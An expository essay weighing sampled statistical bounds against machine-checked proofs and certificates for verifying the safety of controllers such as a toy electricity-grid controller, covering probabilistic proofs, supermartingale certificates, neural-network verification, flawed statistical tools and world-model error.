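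This comparison is the best argument for ignoring a sufficiently small δ. People who reject a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of an unlucky sample should also worry about errors in the machine that checks their proofs. In 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a reasonably fast primality test with no chance of error, but cryptographic software generally still uses the randomised test because it is much faster.

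Rabin stresses that the primality test's error limit holds for each number separately, not just on average, so there are no composites on which the test does badly. Sampled bounds are closely analogous in this respect, since any controller whose violation probability exceeds ε has less than a δ chance of passing the failure-free test, however its designers built it. The primality test is itself a failure-free test with ε set to 3/4, because a composite number "fails" each round at least three quarters of the time, so its chance of passing k rounds is at most (1 − 3/4)ᵏ, or 4⁻ᵏ.

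The primality test needs few rounds because, by Rabin's theorem, the share of witnesses is either zero or at least 75%. Fifteen rounds are enough to bring δ below one in a billion. No theorem shows that an unsafe controller must fail often. Its violation probability could be one in a hundred thousand or one in a hundred million, so the verifier has to choose an ε and do millions of runs to test for it.

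A number that correctly passes is certainly prime, but a controller may still cause a blackout even if p is at most 0.001. This difference concerns ε, the bound on p. The statement "p is at most 0.001" is either true or false, just like "n is prime", and δ limits the chance of wrongly accepting it. The analogy therefore supports tolerating δ, but it doesn't help decide how large an ε society should accept.

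### Fallis on probabilistic proofs

Most mathematicians would still not call Rabin's test a proof. The philosopher Don Fallis has argued since 1997 that they have no good epistemic reason to treat such evidence as inferior. Easwaran summarises the argument in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*. Mathematicians accept proofs that skip steps, are long and complicated, or depend partly on computers. All of these can contain mistakes, and Fallis sees no principle that admits them while excluding probabilistic proofs.

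A long proof may well be more likely to contain an error than thirty rounds of Rabin's test are to give a wrong answer. In *Probabilistic proofs*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Fallis concedes that this is not enough, because many mathematicians already accept that the test can give as much certainty as anyone wants and still refuse to call it a proof. He therefore has to show that ordinary proofs offer no other benefit to knowledge that randomised methods lack. In a follow-up, *more on probabilistic proofs*, he writes that he is inclined to think there is none, and that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, ought to publish results established this way. The most obvious candidate for such a benefit is that other people can recheck a proof, and the case for certificates rests on this.

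Another objection comes from lotteries. Someone who holds one ticket out of a million can be almost certain that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that this person knows it. *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* discusses the comparison, since a probabilistic proof also depends on a random draw. If the objection succeeds, a sampled bound may fall short of knowledge. An operator deciding whether to connect a controller to the grid has less reason to care, because a high probability can justify a decision whether or not it counts as knowledge, just as it gives the ticket holder good reason not to spend the winnings in advance.

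Fallis's argument is also easier to apply to safety than to mathematics. Mathematicians may want a proof to explain why a theorem is true, but a grid operator mainly wants to know whether the bound holds. A certificate that assigns numbers to millions of states explains little anyway.

### Neural networks beyond the reach of exact methods

Sampling is sometimes the only practical way to get an upper bound. Budde and colleagues note in their paper on sound statistical model checking that samplers easily beat exhaustive tools in competitions that allow a margin of error. For neural networks, the obstacle to exact methods is partly theoretical. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues show in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that listing all the inputs on which a network is safe belongs to a class of problems for which nobody expects a fast exact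 algorithm. Their method instead checks random inputs from a region and declares the region safe if all the outputs are. If n samples are all safe, then at least a fraction R of the region is safe with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. This is the failure-free formula with R in place of 1 − ε.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, applied sampling to much larger networks. They wanted to certify that when an image classifier gives an answer with high confidence, a small change to the image won't alter that answer. Exact methods for certifying this property over all inputs had only handled networks with a few hundred parameters. The largest network Blohm and colleagues certified has about 9.5 million.

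They drew random images and recorded how sure the network was about each one and how small a change would flip its answer. From these numbers they derived a curve giving the robustness to expect at each level of sureness. For the largest network they used 989,534 images. They allowed a 1% chance that the guarantee is wrong. The guarantee is that, at any chosen point on the curve, the probability of an image being both confidently classified and more fragile than the curve allows is at most one in ten thousand. Under the failure-free formula, checking one such point fixed in advance would take about 46,000 images. The extra images are needed because the guarantee covers every point on the curve at once. The number of images needed doesn't depend on the size of the images or of the network.

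Blohm and colleagues then tested the guarantees on new images. Of 230 certification runs on 40 networks, 211 gave results consistent with the guarantee and 19 did not. At 99% confidence, one would expect only two or three exceptions, apart from noise in the test itself. They suspect that many of the exceptions arose because they had made their sample by adding noise to a limited set of images, so it may not match the test images. The result for the largest network has another weakness. They used an automated attack to find the smallest change that flips an answer, and such an attack can miss a smaller one, so although the statistics were sound, the result depended partly on how well the attack worked.

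Sampling can also improve a formal method when used as part of it. A common way to verify a neural network is to compute, for each neuron, an interval that contains its value for every permitted input. These intervals tend to grow wider than necessary from layer to layer. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) give a toy network whose output lies between −33 and about 19, while simple interval arithmetic only shows that it lies between −56 and 32. A verifier using those intervals couldn't confirm that the output stays above −40, although it does.

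Their method instead estimates the intervals from random inputs. On image classifiers, at 99% confidence or more, it certified changes up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods could, and up to 3.31 times as large as an earlier probabilistic method could. It also gave answers on competition problems that the leading formal tools had left undecided. But the basic guarantee covers only a stated share of the permitted inputs, and extending it to all of them requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, where there are few samples. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli present the method as a complement to formal verification and consider the two kinds of guarantee fundamentally different.

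Upper bounds for language models have so far been weak. Nazeri and colleagues measured how often a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt, with a budget of a thousand generated words or word fragments. They saw no harmful responses in their main comparisons, but the budget allowed only about 11 to 95 responses per setting, so the upper ends of the 95% intervals lay between 0.04 and 0.28. They also searched for harmful responses directly and added up the exact probabilities of those they found. This gives a lower bound with no δ, often far below one in a million. A lower bound can prove that a model is capable of harm, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound, and in their experiments only sampling provided one.

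Exact methods are improving too. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's inputs into regions that are entirely safe, regions that are entirely unsafe and a shrinking remainder. Adding up the probabilities of these regions gives a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour. Random samples help to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, but the final range holds whichever samples are drawn. *BEAVER* instead uses sampling to choose the prompts and computes exact bounds for each one. The argument from reach is therefore strongest where the system is large and nobody has yet found a way to split it up like this.

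### When harms differ in size

The violation probability counts every violation equally, so on the toy grid a deviation of 0.11 hertz counts as much as a national blackout. Regulators may prefer a quantile, such as the level of harm that 99.9% of episodes don't exceed, or a tail average, such as the average harm in the worst 1% of episodes. Financial firms call the tail average conditional value-at-risk.

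Until recently, statistical model checkers estimated only probabilities and averages. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, extended them to quantiles and tail averages with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For any level of harm, one can compare the share of simulated runs at or below that level with the true probability of staying at or below it. The inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

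Δ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

at every level simultaneously, where n is the number of runs. One batch of runs therefore gives bounds on all the quantiles and tail averages together, without dividing δ among them.

Budde and colleagues tried this on a model of coupon collecting with 17 billion states. The interval for the 30% quantile of the number of draws was 9–11 after 100 runs and 10–11 after 1,000. The interval for the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes shrank from 4.56–10.14 to 7.28–9.21.

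They also found a sound way to stop early. The user checks the results at planned stages and allots half of δ to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on. The tenth stage gets only about a thousandth of δ, but because the margin Δ depends on the logarithm of δ, it is only about 1.7 times as wide as it would be with all of δ and the same number of runs.

Studying rare harms this way takes many runs. With δ at 0.05, a thousand runs give a Δ of about 0.043, so the method can't put a useful upper limit on the 99th percentile of harm. Reducing Δ to 0.001 takes 1.84 million runs, the same as the Okamoto bound, and reducing it to one in a million takes 1.84 trillion. Bounding a single quantile takes far fewer. After 2,995 runs, the user can say with 95% confidence that at most one episode in a thousand will be worse than the worst one simulated, but not how much worse it might be.

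A tail average is meant to answer that question, but for harms it also needs an upper limit on how bad an outcome can be. Budde and colleagues average the lowest outcomes, which suits rewards, where low is bad and nothing falls below zero. With harms, the worst outcomes are the highest ones, and a share Δ of the probability could belong to disasters that never appeared in the sample. In their results for the coupon model, for example, a thousand runs give an interval for the average number of draws that extends from 11.82 to infinity, because the method has no upper limit on the number of draws.

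The user must therefore supply a maximum loss. Suppose a blackout can cut off at most ten million customers, and the regulator wants a bound on the average number cut off in the worst 1% of episodes. After 1.84 million runs, Δ is 0.001, which is a tenth of that worst 1%. The calculation must count this entire tenth as total blackouts, so the bound is at least one million customers even if no simulated episode cut off anyone.

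## The case for accepting only a proof that others can check

A sampled bound can be false even when nobody has made a mistake, because the sampled runs may happen to miss the violations. People who accept only proofs object to this possibility, however small δ is. They want a guarantee that cannot be false if the world model, the safety specification and the rules of logic are correct.

They also want sceptics to be able to check the guarantee themselves. The developer has a stake in the result, and the prover may well be an AI system that nobody fully trusts, so Ammann wants the checker to stay small. Any theorem that passes is true as long as the checker and its axioms are sound.

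### A certificate for infinitely many states

The numbers that proved p ≤ 0.001 for the toy grid are a small example of a supermartingale certificate. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose average next value is never higher than its present value, like a gambler's money when the odds favour the casino. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) gives the rule in a form that also covers systems with infinitely many states. As in the toy grid, a function V gives each state a number of zero or more, and the checker confirms two conditions. First, V is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region. Second, from every state inside it, the average of V after one step is no higher than V now. The probability of ever leaving the safe region is then at most the value of V at the start.

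Abate and Ichtchenko illustrate their method with a gambler whose wealth changes by one dollar at each step. The same arithmetic applies to a grid's energy reserve. Suppose the reserve starts at ten units, and at each step it falls by one unit with probability 0.2 and otherwise rises by one. An empty reserve is a violation. For simplicity, the reserve has no upper limit, so the model has infinitely many states and a run can go on forever.

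Let V(m) = 0.25ᵐ, where m is the number of units left. An empty reserve gets 0.25⁰ = 1, as the first condition requires. For any other m, the average after one step is

0.2 × 0.25ᵐ⁻¹ + 0.8 × 0.25ᵐ⁺¹ = 0.25ᵐ × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.25ᵐ

which is no higher than V(m), so the second condition holds too. The probability that the reserve ever runs out is therefore at most 0.25¹⁰, or just under one in a million. One line of algebra has covered every state and unlimited time.

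The prover didn't have to find the best function. The function 0.5ᵐ passes the check because its average after one step is 0.8 times its present value, but it proves a weaker bound of about one in a thousand. The function 0.2ᵐ would give a bound of about one in ten million, but it fails the check because its average after one step is 1.16 times its present value.

This example is hard to handle by sampling because the reserve could still run out later, however high it climbs, so no run is ever certain to be safe. The user could stop each run after a thousand steps, but then the bound would cover only those steps. Or the user could stop once the reserve reaches fifty units and add 0.25⁵⁰ for the remaining risk, but that figure comes from the certificate.

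Abate and Ichtchenko also give the converse. If the true probability of leaving the safe region is at most some value, there is a certificate that proves this bound. The function that assigns each state its own violation probability is one such certificate, but knowing that a certificate exists does not help anyone find it.

### Certificates that a neural network learns

For most real systems nobody could guess a formula like 0.25ᵐ. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train a neural network to supply the function, and can train the controller along with it. Their reach-avoid supermartingale proves that a system will probably reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. To prove a violation bound of ε, the function must meet four conditions:

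- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 in every starting state.
- It is at least 1/ε in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever its value is at most 1/ε, its average falls by at least some fixed amount at each step.

With ε = 0.001, the function has to climb from 1 to 1,000 before the system can reach an unsafe state, even though it falls on average. By a classical inequality, a non-negative supermartingale reaches a level λ with probability at most its starting value divided by λ, which here is one in a thousand. The steady average fall also rules out the system running forever without reaching either its target or an unsafe state, so it reaches its target with probability at least 0.999.

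A trained network may satisfy these conditions at the states it was trained on and break them elsewhere. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training the network on sampled behaviour, then using a solver, given the full model, to search for any state that breaks a condition. If the solver finds one, training continues. If it proves that there is none, the certificate holds everywhere. The resulting bound has no δ, even though sampling helped to find the certificate.

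The solver needs the model's equations, however, and a simulator that people can run but not inspect doesn't provide them. Statistical model checking still has the advantage for such simulators.

Žikelić and colleagues also criticise some statistical methods for accumulating error over time. Their criticism concerns controllers that choose each action by a randomised procedure with a δ chance of going wrong, so that over a long enough period at least one step will probably go wrong. It doesn't apply to a sampled bound on whole episodes, whose δ applies only once, but such a bound covers only episodes of the simulated length.

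### Transferability and lucky samples

Fallis challenged mathematicians to name a benefit to knowledge that ordinary proofs have and probabilistic ones lack. Easwaran proposes transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of its conclusion by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Randomised primality tests fail this standard. An author can publish a hundred numbers that all failed to show that n is composite, but a patient author could often find a hundred such numbers even if n were composite, so the reader has to trust that the author chose them at random.

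Suppose a controller has a violation probability of 0.01, ten times the permitted 0.001. About 3,025 simulation runs will produce some 2,995 clean ones, and the developer could delete the thirty violations and publish the rest. A sceptic could replay every published run and find nothing wrong, but the runs would be worthless as evidence because the failures were removed. By contrast, a certificate that passes the check is still a proof even if the developer tried a thousand candidates and published the only one that passed.

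Easwaran considers fixing a public list of "random" numbers in advance, such as the digits of π. This doesn't always work, because an author who knows the list can look for a composite number that happens to pass. Likewise, a developer who knew which winds the simulator would produce could adjust the controller until it worked in exactly those winds.

The natural reply is to have the developer commit to the whole test before a public random beacon, like the one in ARIA's plan, generates the seed. The seed is the number from which the simulator computes all its random choices. The developer can commit by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the controller, the world model, the specification and the simulator. Anyone who has the files can confirm that they match the fingerprint and replay the same runs.

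The developer could still commit to twenty slightly different controllers and mention only the one that passed. A public register of every attempt would expose this, and the regulator could divide δ among the attempts. Keeping the total δ at 5% over twenty attempts takes about 6,000 clean runs per attempt instead of 2,995.

Replaying billions of runs takes a lot of computation, but a sceptic can replay a random sample. Suppose a developer reports 4.6 billion clean runs and the sceptic replays 1% of them. If the developer has hidden a thousand violations, the sceptic will almost certainly find at least one. A single hidden violation would probably escape, but the correct 99% confidence bound on the violation rate would then be only about 1.4 times the reported one.

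The sceptic can't detect an unlucky sample by replaying the run, though, because the same seed reproduces the same sample. Detecting it requires a new seed. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, thinks that nobody should ask for more than this. If an author writes that a number is prime, and that readers can confirm it with as many random trials as they like, readers can become convinced without trusting anybody. Jackson adds that ordinary proofs also leave work to the reader. One reader may confirm that 3/10 is less than 4/13 by cross-multiplying and another by comparing decimals. If transferability required everyone to follow identical steps, it would exclude many proofs that mathematicians accept.

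Easwaran had anticipated part of this reply. He grants that readers can run their own trials, but says that they receive evidence, not the author's proof. Fallis responded in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*. He accepts that the community's goals matter, but denies that transferability explains why mathematicians completely reject probabilistic proofs.

For a grid operator, new evidence for the same bound is as useful as the original argument, so Jackson's reply is more persuasive for safety than for mathematics. Easwaran himself notes that the natural sciences get by with results that others can reproduce. But he describes transferability as a social virtue, which a mathematician working alone would not need. Regulators need it more than most mathematicians do, because the developers they deal with may profit from a false result.

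Certificates also require some trust. Ammann points out that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question. A certificate therefore needs something like the same fingerprint. If the developer keeps the controller secret, outsiders can neither replay the runs nor check the certificate without further cryptographic tools.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

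All of this assumes that the verifier reports the correct δ. In their paper on sound statistical model checking, Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the available tools. Five of the eight tools that could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs used a sound method. Only two of the ten that offered sequential stopping, where the tool stops sampling once it has enough runs, did so.

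Many of the unsound methods rely on the bell-curve approximation from introductory statistics. For a probability, the textbook version is the Wald interval, whose width depends on the observed failure rate. If no run fails, that rate is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value p = 0. In the toy grid, where p is actually 0.0008, this would happen in about 92% of samples of a hundred runs.

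Budde and colleagues then measured how much this matters in practice. They took 44 test problems where the goal is to estimate an average reward, set the confidence level to 95%, and repeated each analysis 5,000 times to see how often the interval contained the reference value.

| Method | Lowest coverage in any test | Tests with a statistically significant shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interval, fixed number of runs | 90.8% | 10 of 44 |
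| Chow–Robbins stopping rule | 72.3% | 16 of 44 |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz, fixed number of runs | 99.9% | 0 of 44 |

The Chow–Robbins rule recomputes a normal interval after every run and stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. In its worst test, it was wrong more than five times as often as it should have been. The sound methods never erred more often than they should have, but one of them, a sequential version of Hoeffding's inequality, did not finish within ten minutes on 39 of the 44 problems.

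The normal interval is especially unreliable when rare outcomes are large. Budde and colleagues built a small model in which a rare outcome with a high reward strongly affects the average. With 500 runs, the 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. If the rare outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, 500 runs miss it about 61% of the time, and the data then give no sign that the estimated average is too low.

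These faults are specific to particular tools, and users can avoid them by choosing the Clopper–Pearson interval and fixing the number of runs in advance. But the survey weakens the argument that δ can be as small as anyone likes. A developer can set δ to one in a billion in a tool whose real error rate is far higher, and a regulator who sees only the final number won't know.

### How exact tools go wrong

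Tools that avoid sampling have also had serious errors. The usual algorithm for exact probabilistic model checking is value iteration. It starts by assigning 0 to every state except the one representing a violation, then repeatedly replaces each state's number with the average of its successors' numbers. Many programs stop when the numbers have almost stopped changing, but Budde and colleagues note that this can give arbitrarily wrong results.

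Value iteration can stop far too early on a slow system. Suppose that a grid stays in a "drifting" state with probability 0.999999 at each step, and otherwise moves to "violated" or "settled" with equal probability. It must eventually reach one of the two, so the true violation probability, p, is 0.5. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0, which rises to 0.0000005 after one step. If the program is set to stop when a step changes the estimate by less than 0.000001, it stops there and reports a probability a million times too low. A sampler with a sensible number of completed runs would not make that mistake.

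A certificate check would catch this error. If the prover assigns 0.0000005 to the drifting state, the average after one step is about 0.000001, which is higher, so the check fails. Researchers have also repaired the algorithm with interval iteration, which computes a second series of estimates from above and stops only when the two series are close together.

Rounding is another source of error. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits, so a computer stores 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ as exactly 1. A program that computed the probability of a safe run and subtracted it from 1 could report that a violation is impossible. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by formally verifying an implementation that uses floating-point numbers. A certificate checker can also avoid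 rounding by using exact fractions, such as 1/5 instead of 0.2.

The checker may have bugs too. For a model like the toy grid, a second team could write an independent checker in an afternoon. But even a formally verified checker like that of Chatterjee and colleagues may depend on compilers and processors that nobody has fully verified, and any simulator may too.

Worse, the theorem behind a type of certificate may be false. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan called "Almost-sure safety guarantees of stochastic zero-control barrier functions do not hold". Barrier functions are closely related to the certificates above. If the theorem is wrong, a certificate can pass every check and still prove nothing about safety. Statistical methods also rest on theorems, which can be misstated. Budde and colleagues report that the conference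 version of their paper reversed two inequalities of the Okamoto bound.

Finally, a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. If someone types 1 hertz instead of 0.1 hertz into the specification, the prover will prove that the grid stays within 1 hertz. A simulator that used the same specification would repeat the error. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the proofs, and wants better tools for people to audit both.

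Sampling can still expose many faults in a proof. If a certificate is meant to prove that p ≤ 0.001, the expected number of violations in 2,995 simulated runs is at most about three. If the bound held, the chance of finding twenty or more would be less than one in a billion, so such a result would mean that the proof or the simulator almost certainly has a fault.

### Possibly perfect software

If a proof can be wrong, it makes sense to ask how probable that is. Littlewood and Rushby developed a method for using such a probability. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood apply this method to software that must meet deadlines. Engineers often say that formal analysis gives an "absolute guarantee" that the software will never miss a deadline. Burns and Littlewood interpret this as a claim that the software is perfect in that respect,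 and assign a probability to the claim being false.

Their system has two channels and fails only if both do. Channel A performs every function and is too complicated to prove correct, but tests show that it rarely fails. Channel B performs only the critical functions and is simple enough for formal analysis. Suppose A fails on one demand in a thousand and B has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being imperfect. The system's failure probability is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000.

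Engineers can't normally multiply like this, because two channels may fail together, like the camera and the laser in fog. Experiments have confirmed that the failures of independently written programs tend to coincide. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by assuming that B, if imperfect, fails every time A does. If B is perfect, the system never fails. Whether B is perfect was settled when its designers finished it and doesn't depend on which demand defeats A, so the probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

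The two numbers are hard to estimate. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a careful team built the system, in which case A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. If the team was careless, the figures are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Multiplying the average estimate for each channel gives about 1.2 in 100,000. The correct average is about 1 in 10,000, eight times higher, because both channels are likely to be bad together. Burns and Littlewood argue that the two estimates can be independent for deadlines, since engineers measure how long A's code takes but calculate an upper limit for B's from models of the code and the processor.

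Those calculations can still be wrong. For example, the processor manual may misstate a delay. Burns and Littlewood observe that a simpler model of the code and hardware usually gives a looser limit on the running time but more confidence that the limit holds. Similarly, users of sampled bounds with a fixed number of runs can accept a larger ε to get a smaller δ.

### A difference of kind or of degree

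Proved and sampled bounds differ in degree if we judge them only by their chance of being wrong. Suppose a checked certificate has a one-in-10,000 chance of resting on a mistake in the software or the mathematics. If a sampled bound has the same chance of a mistake plus a δ of one in a billion, its total chance of being wrong is higher by only one part in 100,000. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, which weakens this argument. A theorem gives δ, but the chance of a mistake has to be estimated by judgement, and it may differ between the two methods. A certificate has an advantage if its checker is small and formally verified, since Budde and colleagues' survey suggests that statistical tools deserve less trust than they usually get.

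Unlike a correctly executed sample, a correct proof from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion. Easwaran discusses a similar idea called "conditional certainty", meaning certainty provided that nothing has gone wrong. Fallis objects that mathematicians accept proofs with missing steps, which don't provide this certainty. For example, Gödel only sketched the proof of his second incompleteness theorem, and a full version took decades to appear. This is a good objection to conditional certainty as a description of mathematics, but it doesn't apply to a certificate that a machine checks in full.

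If a proof is false, someone can find and correct the mistake, such as an invalid step or a bug in the checker. Auditing won't reveal an unlucky sample, because it involves no mistake; only more runs can. However, sampling errors are independent across systems tested with separate seeds, whereas a false theorem or a faulty checker could invalidate the certificates of every system that relied on it.

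A regulator who can get a certificate at a reasonable price therefore has good reason to insist on both a certificate and simulation of the system. If the system is a black box and no certificate is available, a sampled bound with a sound method, a public seed and a very small δ is nearly as reliable, but even the most careful audit might miss an error in it.

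## The case that errors in the world model outweigh both

The certificate for the toy grid and the 2,995 clean runs both describe a model with four states and fixed probabilities. If the real wind is gustier than the model allows, both bounds may not hold for the real grid. People who hold the third position think this shared risk of model error is so much larger than δ that an operator gains little by choosing proof over sampling.

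### Dickson's critique and the replies to it

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. Their proofs did not cover the landing itself or the effects of a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the total failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

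Engineers also calculate how likely a bridge is to fail or a drone to crash, but Dickson points out that they treat these figures as "just estimates and not guarantees". By that standard, a proved bound of 0.001 on a real grid is no more a guarantee than a sampled bound.

Dickson doubts that anyone can build good enough models of the most serious threats. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier to bound the risk that a given DNA sequence has harmful uses. Dickson thinks that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require physically simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its starting state. Dickson expects AI to help much more with proving theorems than with building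 models, so the main difficulty would remain even if proofs became easier.

Ammann replied in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be vague without being wrong. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 can be correct without predicting the temperature or including every starting condition. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, allows for everything the real system can do, and possibly more. To rule out infection by a virus, Ammann would check whether any protein the virus codes for could let it into human cells by pairing with a protein on their surface. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, a tradeoff that Ammann accepts.

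But the check covers only one route to harm. Dickson had also mentioned DNA that someone inserts directly into a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Such DNA doesn't need a protein to get through the membrane.

Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, describes his and Tegmark's proposal more narrowly. Their DNA machine would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Proving that a machine obeys a list requires much less knowledge of biology, but safety then depends on the board's judgement. The founding paper's example is more ambitious because it requires a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson's objection therefore applies to the founding paper, even if it doesn't apply to Omohundro's proposal.

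Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had the chance to co-author the founding paper, is harsher. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he compares the biological modelling the approach would need to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. He also objects that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite powerful AI to argue that they are necessary. He would like to see a demonstration project.

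Ammann limits the claim to domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It doesn't cover chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. The dispute over a grid controller is therefore mostly about how good the world model is, while neither side expects a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose assistant.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They respond that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

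### The chance that the analysis is wrong

To compare model errors with δ, one needs a way to put both into numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide one for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the analysis is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the analysis is right, times the chance that it is right, plus the risk if it is wrong, times the chance that it is wrong. A verifier bounds only the risk if the analysis is right, P(X | A).

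Suppose a verifier reports a bound of one in a billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. The table shows how the total risk depends on the risk if the model is wrong, assuming that the risk equals the bound if the model is correct.

| Risk if the model is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Certain catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
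| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A reported bound of one in a million is a good guide to the total risk only if the risk under a wrong model is also around one in a million or less. If the risk under a wrong model is one in a thousand, the total is a thousand times the reported figure.

This changes which improvements are worth making. If the risk under a wrong model is one in a thousand, tightening the bound from one in a million to one in a billion takes a thousand times as many simulation runs but only halves the total risk, from two in a million to one in a million. Halving the chance of a wrong model would then halve the total risk again.

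The best argument for the third position uses the same numbers. A δ of one in a billion is a million times smaller than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong model, so replacing the sample with a proof would barely help. But the argument doesn't apply to a δ of 5%, which is fifty times larger than that chance.

Estimates of error in other scientific work give a rough check on the one-in-a-thousand figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get. Only some serious errors lead to retraction, but biomedical papers are also a poor match for a world model that several teams have audited. A closer case is a 1999 safety analysis for a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. It used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of creating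 a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in that argument in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected bound was even more reassuring, at below one in a trillion per year. A flawed analysis can still reach a conclusion that is safe enough, so the risk under a wrong model matters a great deal. It is also the hardest term to estimate, because a new kind of AI system has no record comparable to the past blackouts a grid operator can study.

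Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three requirements: an adequate background theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A verified proof would not have helped, because it rules out only errors in the calculation. Suppose the chance of error is 0.01% in the theory, 1% in the model and 0.1% in the calculation. The chance of at least one error is about 1.11%, and a perfect proof lowers it to 1.01%.

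Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, an error is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because nearly all the room for error is above it. They accept that no argument can remove the chance of its own failure, but recommend adding independent arguments. If two grid models from separate teams each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, the chance of both being wrong would be one in a million. If both teams used the same wind records, their errors would not be independent and the chance would be much higher.

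*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) later applied the same reasoning to law. It discusses a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. When an estimate is that small, a court learns more from the chance that the estimate is wrong than from the estimate itself. Similarly, a proof that a violation is impossible in the model leaves open how likely the model is to be wrong.

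### How sampling error gets into a proof

A proof about a model has no δ of its own, but the model's numbers come from outside the proof. David Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* proposes proving that a car follows rules that keep it from causing a crash, as long as its sensors work and other road users obey the law. The probability that the sensors work would come from ordinary reliability engineering, so the proof depends on a measured failure rate. It also doesn't cover a negligent driver hitting the car.

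*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) improves a method that builds the whole model from data, estimating each transition probability and giving it a confidence interval. The standard version divides the allowed error probability δ equally among the transitions, so that all the intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. A program then computes the range of results that the intervals allow. This step involves no sampling, but the range still holds only with confidence 1 − δ.

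The toy grid shows what this means in practice. Suppose that engineers know every probability except r, the chance that a strained grid goes to violated at the next step, with the chance of settling adjusting to match. The two equations from before become

x = 0.2y

y = 0.5x + r

and their solution is x = 2r/9. The violation probability is therefore at most 0.001 exactly when r is at most 0.0045.

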